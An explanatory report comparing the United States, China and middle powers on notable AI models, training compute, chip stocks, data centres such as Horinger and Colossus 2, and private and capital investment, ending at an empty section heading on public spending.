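# How large the gap in AI computing power and investment is between the United States, China and the middle powers

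## Which countries build the notable and the largest AI models?

Countries differ widely in the chips, data centres, money and laboratories needed to build advanced AI models. The United States leads on most measures, China usually comes second, and the middle powers follow at a distance. The middle powers are other countries with the means to pursue their own AI strategy, such as the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states.

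Much of the difference is due to compute, meaning the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, or the stock of chips that supplies it. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips adjust these numbers repeatedly as the model processes text. Answering users after training requires further calculation. Researchers measure this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a training run is the model's training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute whose databases underlie many comparisons between countries, calculates this total for Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It multiplies six operations by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

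Chips vary too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and adds up the results. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit measures the capacity to do computing work, not the amount of work done in training, which is measured in FLOP.

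A single chip can involve up to three countries: the one where it is located, the one where its owner is headquartered, and the one whose laboratory uses it. American cloud companies often build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent computing power offshore, so a Chinese laboratory might train a model on American-owned chips in Singapore. A chip's owner and user can also be different companies in the same country. For example, Epoch AI records that SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic uses it. Model counts assign each model to the country of the laboratory that developed it, so they do not show who owned the chips used or where those chips were located.

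### Notable models

The most quoted comparison between countries counts notable models, which Epoch AI's staff select by hand from a larger database. A model qualifies if it was the best at the time on a recognised benchmark, has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, or is historically significant. It also qualifies if it cost more to train than both $1 million and 1% of the most expensive model's training cost. Staff may add other models that they judge equally important.

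Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the resulting counts every year. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a snapshot of the database from 12 February 2026. According to that snapshot, the United States released 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5. The United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong released one each. Germany, Japan, India and the Gulf states do not appear in the chart, which covers only selected areas.

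A handful of companies produced most of these models. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, for a total of 43, which is most of the American count. Alibaba's 11 are more than a third of China's. South Korea's third place depends on LG, which released four of the country's five models. National counts therefore partly reflect how often a few firms release models. Epoch AI reduces this effect by preferring the version in each model family that took the most compute, but it also includes other versions that are notable in their own right.

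Releases of notable models fell in 2025 in every major area, including China, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*. The Next Web (2026) reported that China had doubled its output, as the 2025 figures suggest when compared with the older counts for 2024. For that year, the *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 40 models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. Those counts are out of date because Epoch AI kept adding 2024 models after the report was published. The 2026 edition's breakdown by type of release gives a revised 2024 total of 98, against 58 for the three areas in the older count. Since releases fell in 2025, the revised data must include more than 50 notable models from the United States and more than 30 from China for 2024. The 2025 figures of 50 and 30 will probably rise as well, since Epoch AI adds prominent models within days but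 can take months to add lesser ones.

Selecting models by hand may also bias the count against China. When Epoch AI studied the growth of Chinese training runs in January 2025, it dropped the notability requirement because Chinese models had historically been less likely to meet it. It said its coverage of Chinese models might still be worse, despite a focused effort to find them. Both points suggest the true Chinese count is somewhat higher than the published one, at least for earlier years.

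Another problem is that Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, so an international collaboration can count twice. This hardly matters for most countries, but it matters a great deal for Britain because Google DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American parent. The 2026 AI Index lists DeepMind's work under Google in its tally of organisations, and it credits Britain with one notable model for the year.

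### Large-scale models

Counting models by size avoids having to judge which ones are notable. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models whose training took more than 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The search covered benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English. The models came from the United States (43), China (19), the United Kingdom (6), other single countries (10) and multinational collaborations (3).

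By September 2025, China had overtaken the United States in the number of large-scale AI models. Of the 453 models in Epoch AI's cumulative data, 169 were Chinese, 151 were American, 63 were multinational, 9 were British and 61 came from other single countries. At the start of that year, China had about 108 and the United States about 110, so China added about 50% more models than the United States did over those months.

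This reversal is somewhat suspect, because the number of large-scale models counted for a country depends a good deal on how thorough the search is. In the first count, in late March 2024, Rahman and colleagues found 19 Chinese models and 43 American ones. The later data contain about 65 Chinese and 64 American models for the same date. The first search had set aside 86 further candidates because their training details were unconfirmed, and later work evidently added many models, especially Chinese ones. Epoch AI's own summary above the data still describes more than half of large-scale models as American. That no longer matches the data, in which the American share would be 47% even if every multinational model were counted as American.

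Britain has 42 models in the same summary but only 9 in the data. The difference is probably due to DeepMind, which Rahman and colleagues treated as British until April 2023, when it merged with Google's other AI team, and as multinational afterwards. Britain's position therefore ranges from a distant third in the world to barely present, depending on the convention used.

A bigger weakness is that the threshold is fixed at 10^23 FLOP while training compute keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times the threshold. In 2017 only DeepMind's two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had crossed it. By August 2026 Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025)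 listed 20 countries and territories with at least one such model, including Bulgaria and Ukraine but not India. Passing the threshold no longer places a laboratory at the frontier, but it does show that the laboratory can raise a modest sum and train a competent small model.

The United States overtakes China when the threshold is raised a hundredfold, to 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above this higher threshold. Counting Google DeepMind as American, 26 came from developers in the United States, 4 from China, 2 from France and 1 from Saudi Arabia. The American share rises from 33% of models above the lower threshold to 79% above the higher one, while China's falls from 37% to 12%. These shares are approximate because Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed the higher threshold. Epoch AI estimates in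 *Data on AI Models* that each training run of this size costs tens of millions of dollars.

### Training compute

The table shows the largest known training run in each country, taken from the same list, beside the country's 2025 model count. The last column is Grok 4's training compute divided by that of the country's largest model.

| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | Largest known run, FLOP | Grok 4 relative to it |
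|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 26 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 1 |
| China | 30 | 4 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | about 14 times |
| France | 1 | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | about 24 times |
| Saudi Arabia | not listed | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Aramco Metabrain) | about 45 times |
| South Korea | 5 | 0 | none identified above 10^25 | more than 50 times |

Among the middle powers, releasing more notable models has not meant training larger ones. South Korea released five notable models in 2025 and France released one, but the French company Mistral had trained two models at a scale that no Korean laboratory was known to have reached by the middle of that year.

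The ratio of 14 for China is uncertain. It depends on the training compute of GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and Epoch AI labels that figure low-precision. When developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, these inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size would put the ratio anywhere between 6 and 31. The method overestimated compute for all three individual Chinese models in the test, including DeepSeek-v2, for which the estimate was 4.6 times the true value. If the estimate for GLM-4-Plus is also too high, the true ratio is above 14.

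The list of models above 10^25 FLOP is also out of date, because it is from mid-2025 and Chinese laboratories have trained larger models since. Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in 2026, was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement. The parameter count alone does not determine the training compute, because K3 activates only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, at a time, and compute also depends on the amount of training text. Still, a Chinese training compute record from before mid-2025 is unlikely to have survived to the end of 2026.

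The American record is probably out of date as well. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP. Based on the trend at the time, Epoch's researchers expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Grok 4 remained the largest known training run well into 2026, but this may be due more to limited disclosure than to newer runs being no larger.

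*Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg) adds up training compute by country for every notable model with a compute estimate, dividing multinational models equally among the countries involved. In data up to August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of this compute.

The list of models above 10^25 FLOP is the best guide to the split between those two. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and these total about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP. American models make up 90% of that, Chinese models 7%, French models just under 3% and the Saudi model just under 1%. Grok-3 accounts for more than a third of the total, and without it the American share falls to 84% and the Chinese share rises to 11%.

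These shares are biased in both directions. Eight of the American models have no numerical estimate and so add nothing to the American total, but most Chinese models fall below the cutoff, so the Chinese total omits them. Even if thirty Chinese models the size of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (7.9 × 10^24 FLOP each) were added, and no American ones, the American total would still be about three and a half times the Chinese.

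The ratio in notable models can be 50 to 30, or 1.7 to 1, while the ratio in the compute of the largest models is 13 to 1, because the count gives every model the same weight. A model can qualify with a benchmark result, or with a training budget one hundredth of the record, and it then counts as much as Grok 4.

Spending by individual companies shows the same mismatch. Anthropic released seven notable models in 2025, while MiniMax and Z.ai, two of China's better-known start-ups, released five between them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as those two companies combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more.

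The gap had been growing for several years before that. Epoch AI took the ten largest training runs at each point in time, inside and outside China, and fitted trends to the language models among them. From late 2021 to January 2025, training compute grew 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At its own growth rate, China would have needed about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached, which implies a roughly eightfold gap between the two trends. These estimates depend on the method, and an alternative fit put Chinese growth at 3.5-fold a year and the delay at a year and a half.

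### What the estimates leave out

These compute figures depend on what laboratories disclose, and the largest American laboratories disclose little. Epoch AI has a training-compute figure for only 38% of the 3,731 models in its database. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most demanding systems. Stanford HAI therefore warns that although American models appear to be more compute-intensive, the comparison with China in recent years "cannot be fully substantiated". The available figures are also imprecise, as Epoch AI considers a "confident" estimate accurate to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30.

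Better disclosure seems unlikely to reverse the ranking of the United States and China. The missing figures belong disproportionately to American companies with very large stocks of chips, so filling them in would more likely widen the American lead than narrow it. But the middle powers have so few large models that one undisclosed training run in Seoul or Abu Dhabi could change the order among them.

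The largest training run does not always produce the best model. Grok 4 was trained on more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* One suspected reason is that xAI lacked better training methods that its rivals had found through experiments. Chinese models have also stayed closer to American models in performance than in compute, trailing them by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

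Experiments of that kind need their own chips. Epoch AI compared total research spending with the cost of final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that the final runs used only a minority of the compute. Most of the rest goes to work that isn't counted in a model's published FLOP, and serving users takes further compute. A laboratory that can carry out one run of 10^25 FLOP may therefore have far fewer chips than it needs to develop such models routinely. The American position is strongest in chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%.

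## How much AI computing capacity does each country hold?

Epoch AI has published three estimates of each country's share of the world's AI computing capacity. They put China's share at 15%, about 10% and just over 5%, while the American share is above 70% in all three. The estimates differ because each is based on a different kind of record.

| Method | Period | United States | China | Basis for assigning a chip to a country |
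|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known GPU clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Location of the cluster |
| Customs and production records | Since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Country where the chip ended up |
| Chip ownership | End of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers alone) | just over 5% | Home country of the company that owns the chip |

### Clusters, customs records and owners

The 15% comes from a list of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips installed together) that Epoch AI compiled from news reports, company announcements and similar public sources. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance on the list. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

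Such a list leaves out any cluster that nobody has reported. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Counting the missing Chinese clusters alone would put China's share above 15%. But the list also misses American chips that cloud companies install without announcing them. The other two methods, which do not depend on announcements, both give China a smaller share, so the American omissions were probably larger. The list also dates quickly, because the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind it.

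Epoch AI based its estimate of 72% and about 10% on customs records from around the world, plus the chips that China makes itself. This method includes chips that no company has announced, but its accuracy depends on the customs records. Juniewicz compared the two sides of one trade route in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Most of these servers would therefore appear in Chinese import records but not in Malaysian export records.

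Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate of China's share. It divides sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending. The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

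This estimate leaves out smuggled chips. For China, it also covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, so the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers may appear in the customs-based figure but not in this one. A smaller error comes from timing, because Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its maker books the sale, which can be months before the chip is running in a data centre.

### Smuggled and rented chips

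The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some chips have still reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That figure blends two estimates. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of these. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg has reported that the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seem to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scales the result up to a median of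 530,000, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors on China's grey market by the volume each sells, which gives 700,000.

The detection rate matters most and has the weakest support, since it draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two earlier estimates offer little independent confirmation. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's figure and the grey-market half of Epoch AI's model both build on the think tank's estimate.

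Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock by the median estimate, which would raise China's share from just over 5% to about 8%. The world total would not change, because the ownership data already include these chips as Nvidia sales to other buyers. China's share would be a little under 7% at the low end of the range and about 13% at the high end, where more than half of its compute would be smuggled. The median result is close to the customs-based 10%, so smuggling could account for most of the difference between the ownership and customs methods. Even with the smuggled chips, China remained far behind the United States, with under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half of what Google owned.

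Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which current American rules generally allow. None of the three shares counts this capacity as China's. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* article, puts it at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million is more than half of what China held at the end of 2025, but it would be only about 2% of the world total at the end of 2026 if computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Outsiders have little means of checking the rental figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme to learn how China uses compute.

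AI computing capacity is growing so fast that any fixed total is out of date within months. Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than China's stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

### Power and the number of data centres

Electricity is another way to measure capacity, since the power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Analysts estimate such totals by adding up the rated power of the chips sold, then allowing for servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 20 million of them would need 14 GW, or 28 GW with overheads. That is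 close to the AI Index figure, although the real stock includes chips that need more or less power than an H100 for the same work.

If power were divided the same way as compute in the customs-based estimate, the United States would have about 21 GW of the 29.6 GW, China 3 GW and all other countries 5 GW. China's real figure is probably higher, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same amount of computing.

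The number of data centres is a much more common statistic. The AI Index lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China. These counts are a poor measure of AI computing capacity because they include data centres of every size and purpose. A small facility that hosts company websites counts as much as a site with several hundred thousand AI chips. Germany has more data centres than China, although China had 15% of GPU cluster performance and Germany's share was marginal.

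Even buildings on the same campus can differ in how much AI computing capacity they hold. Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. Satellite images show far fewer cooling towers on the roofs in the north zone than in the other two (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that must be removed. The northern buildings are therefore unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

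### Horinger and Colossus 2

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, one in Ulanqab and one in Wuhu. The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic also uses.

Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates it, starting from the site's cooling equipment. The equipment visible on four buildings could support 286 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity available to the computers. The paper scales such capacities down to about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. Three of the four buildings appear to be running, since coloured "ghosts" on their cooling-tower fans in some images indicate that the blades were moving.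 The paper then identifies which Huawei chips were on sale about four months before each building opened, and arrives at an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on better evidence for Memphis, because SpaceX's stock market filing gives the number of processors in each phase, about 440,000 in total. The comparison below uses the Horinger figures from November 2026 and the Colossus 2 figures from August 2026.

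| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger relative to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | about 113,000 | about 440,000 | 26% |
| Compute, H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | about 1,180 | 41% |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. It has nearly four times as many chips, and each does about three and a half times as much computing. Horinger's Ascend 910C chips each have about 0.76 times the capacity of an Nvidia H100, while the Nvidia B200 and B300 chips in Colossus 2 have about 2.5 times. Each Nvidia chip also uses more electricity than an Ascend chip, but less than three and a half times as much, so Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. Comparing data centres by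 electrical power alone would therefore make the gap look much smaller than it is.

Epoch AI's cost figures work out at about $38 million per megawatt for both sites at every stage of construction it lists, which suggests that it calculated them from power at a single rate. If so, the 18% for cost follows directly from the 18% for power and cannot show whether Huawei pays more or less than SpaceXAI for the same amount of computing.

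The estimate of Horinger's computing power is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 would be 31 times as large as Horinger at the bottom of that range and 8 times as large at the top. Measuring in H100-equivalents also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which affect real performance, especially when a model is answering users.

The gap between the two sites is likely to widen in the next few months. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026, while a third building should bring Colossus 2 to 1.8 million by the end of February 2027. Horinger would then have less than 6% of Colossus 2's compute. Horinger's next building, with newer Huawei chips, should open in early 2028 and raise the site's total to 141,000.

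### The middle powers

According to the customs-based estimate, countries other than the United States and China hold about 18% of the world's AI compute. Some of this is in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where cloud companies serve foreign customers. The middle powers together therefore hold less than 18%, and most must each hold only a small part of the world total.

The middle powers own even less computing capacity than the amount located in them suggests, because American hyperscalers commonly build abroad. It is uncertain how much of that capacity is American-owned, since Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover where a company's chips are located. In the same data, the five hyperscalers and Chinese buyers account for about 76% of the world's compute, and xAI for roughly another 3%, so companies from the middle powers can own at most about a fifth. That fifth also includes the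 compute of American cloud companies such as CoreWeave and the smuggled chips that the data assign to other buyers.

One ranking puts the United Arab Emirates at 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 20 million that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. That figure almost certainly includes planned sites as well as existing ones. Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters includes projects that companies or governments have announced but not finished, labeled "Planned". They include a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with 20 million H100-equivalents, expected in 2030, and the second phase of OpenAI's Stargate UAE with 2.5 million, expected in 2029.

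Adding them together is also wrong because Stargate UAE is part of the 5 GW campus, so the sum counts some capacity twice.

Epoch AI based the 20 million figure, a very rough guess, on the announced power supply and the expected completion date. It assumes that chips in 2030 will do far more computing per megawatt than today's. The next table compares such guesses for five planned sites with the compute they would hold at Colossus 2's current computing per megawatt. The plans date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

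| Planned site | Power | Expected | Epoch AI's guess, H100-equivalents | At Colossus 2's compute per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, UAE | 5 GW | 2030 | 20 million | 5.9 million |
| Southwest South Korea | 3 GW | 2028 | 5.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | 2031 | 5.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Fluidstack campus, France | 1 GW | 2028 | 1.3 million | 1.2 million |
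| Reliance, Jamnagar, India | 1 GW | 2027 | 1.1 million | 1.2 million |

The South Korean project would have twice the electrical power of the Saudi one, but their estimated compute is the same because the Saudi project would be completed later and the estimate assumes it will use better chips. A ranking based on these numbers would place countries higher for announcing large projects that are many years away.

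If the Abu Dhabi campus is finished, the Emirates will share its computing capacity with several American companies. G42, an Emirati company, is to build the campus and operate it with them, and Epoch AI lists both G42 and the American companies as users.

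## How large is the gap in investment?

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese companies received. These figures come from Stanford HAI's AI Index and cover venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013. The table compares them with the 2024 figures in the *2025 AI Index report* (2025).

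| Country | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | US total relative to it, 2024 | US total relative to it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 109.1 | 285.9 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 9.3 | 12.4 | 12 times | 23 times |
| United Kingdom | 4.5 | 5.9 | 24 times | 48 times |
| France | 2.6 | 4.4 | 42 times | 66 times |
| Canada | 2.9 | 4.3 | 38 times | 67 times |
| India | 1.2 | 4.1 | 94 times | 70 times |
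| Germany | 2.0 | 3.9 | 55 times | 73 times |
| South Korea | 1.3 | 1.8 | 82 times | 161 times |
| Japan | 0.9 | 1.1 | 117 times | 258 times |

American investment rose 160% in 2025, Chinese investment 32% and European investment 7%. Growth rates calculated from the table are slightly higher for the United States and China because Quid, the data supplier, keeps adding companies to its database, which raises its totals for past years. The American share of the world total rose from 72% to 83% in one year, while the share of all countries other than the United States and China fell from 21.5% to 13.5%.

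India is the only country in the table that gained on the United States, with investment up about three and a half times from a very low base. One year's ranking of the middle powers means little because a few funding rounds can change it. Sweden received $4.3 billion in 2024, nearly as much as Britain, but less than $1 billion in 2025. The United Arab Emirates received $1.8 billion in 2024 but was not in the top fifteen in 2025.

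### Large deals and new companies

Large single deals also increase the American total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in March 2025, more than the $33.3 billion that all Chinese and European AI companies together received that year. Anthropic's $13 billion round in September was larger than China's total for the year. Without these two rounds, the United States would still have received about $233 billion in investment, 19 times as much as China. Worldwide, 28 deals exceeded $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

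The gap in the number of newly funded AI companies is much smaller. The United States had 1,953 in 2025, Britain 172 and China 161, so the American lead over Britain was 11 to 1 in companies but 48 to 1 in money. Britain lacks very large funding rounds more than it lacks start-ups.

The United States' lead is smaller over a longer period. From 2013 to 2025 American companies attracted $757 billion and Chinese companies $132 billion, a ratio of 5.7 to 1, up from a cumulative 3.9 to 1 at the end of 2024. The totals were $34 billion for Britain, $20 billion for Canada, $17 billion for Germany, $16 billion for France, $15 billion for India, $11 billion for South Korea and $7 billion for Japan.

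The gap has widened recently mostly because American private investment has grown. China's 2025 total was about a quarter above its average for the previous twelve years, while the American total was more than seven times its own average.

These totals assign each investment to the country of the company that receives it, wherever the investor is based. For example, the Japanese company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX joined OpenAI and Oracle in launching Stargate, a venture that plans to invest $100 billion to $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. Japan and the Emirates so invest more in AI than their own start-ups receive, but the data centres add to American capacity.

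### Chinese state money

Quid uses language-processing software to search news, company records, patent databases and similar sources for investments. Its totals for private investment exclude government-backed funding, which matters most for China. Chinese authorities invest through government guidance funds, which the state sets up to seek both financial returns and policy goals. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies.

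That $184 billion is more than all the private investment Chinese AI companies have attracted since 2013. Together they total about $316 billion, which would reduce the American lead since 2013 from 5.7:1 to 2.4:1. This comparison favors China because it includes guidance-fund money from before 2013 but no American public money.

State money makes less difference to the current gap. Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is under $8 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment in 2025 gives a total of about $20 billion, and the United States had 14 times as much. The funds may well invest more now than their long-run average, but even at three times that average, the American total would be about eight times China's. In March 2025, China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

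Private investment also excludes what established companies spend from their own profits. This distorts the comparison most in generative AI, which includes language models. American companies in that field received $163.6 billion in 2025 and Chinese companies $1.5 billion. That ratio of 110 to 1 is hard to reconcile with the fact that Chinese models trail American ones by only seven months on average. Much of the mismatch arises because Alibaba, which released more than a third of China's notable models that year, is a listed company that pays for its own research. In August 2026 it sold new shares worth HK$80 billion, or about $10 billion, to invest in AI. The sale raised nearly as much as China's entire private AI investment in 2025, but it would not count as private investment.

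### Capital expenditure

Established companies pay for most data centres through capital expenditure, their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Capital expenditure now far exceeds private investment. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in the blog series *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026.

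Tencent and Alibaba spent 131.9 billion yuan in the same quarter, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). That is about $19 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar, the rate used for all conversions below.

| Company | Home country | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | United States | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | United States | about $45 billion |
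| Meta | United States | $34.9 billion |
| Tencent | China | $11.6 billion |
| Alibaba | China | $7.2 billion |

The four American companies spent 11 times as much as the two Chinese ones. Amazon and Alphabet alone spent seven times as much. Both ratios are well below the 23 to 1 in private investment, but they still overstate the gap because they exclude other large Chinese builders, such as Huawei and TikTok's owner ByteDance, which are not listed companies. If these and other Chinese companies together spent as much as Tencent and Alibaba did, the ratio would be between 5 and 6 to 1. That ratio would still exclude spending by the American companies Oracle, SpaceXAI and specialist cloud providers such as CoreWeave.

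Not all of this money buys AI equipment. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. A forecast in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share of hyperscalers' 2026 spending at about 75%. Tencent's total includes land, offices and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). It also includes prepayments. Tencent executive James Mitchell called payments in the second and third quarters abnormally high, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). A single quarter's figures may therefore somewhat overstate China's investment.

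Higher prices also account for some of the growth, so spending can rise faster than the computing capacity it buys. Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion and cited the cost of memory, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Alibaba also attributed part of its increase to component prices.

In other respects, capital expenditure understates the American position. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments for computing infrastructure, energy and other things, and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad, but their disclosed commitments would have to be enormous to be comparable to Alphabet's.

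Adding capital expenditure to private investment would count some money twice. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, so part of what investors give them goes to cloud companies, which spend it on chips.

### Plans for the next two years

The American companies plan to keep increasing their spending. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) reported that Meta's budget for 2025 was $70 billion to $72 billion. Meta's budget for 2026 is roughly double that, at $135 billion to $145 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

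Chinese companies' spending plans are flatter. Tencent expects its spending to stay near the current peak through 2027 and then probably decline. Alibaba promised to spend over 380 billion yuan (about $54 billion) in three years, less than Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Alibaba is ahead of that plan, having spent 118 billion yuan in just two quarters. But 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November that the company might reduce its long-term targets because of new rules on exports of computing power. Wu still expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

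Available cash limits investment by both Chinese and American companies. Tencent's capital expenditure was 39% of its revenue in the third quarter, and Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan, meaning it spent that much more than its operations brought in. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow. Over twelve months, the combined free cash flow of the four American companies fell by 70%, to $62 billion. A further large increase in American spending will therefore depend more on borrowing or rapid revenue growth.

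In the middle powers, some of the largest planned investments come from American companies. Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India in December 2025, over four times what Indian AI companies received from private investors that year. Amazon plans to invest over $35 billion in India by 2030, partly in logistics. Google plans to spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany from 2026 to 2029. These projects bring data centres to the host countries, but American companies own much of the equipment.

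### Public spending in the United States and Europe

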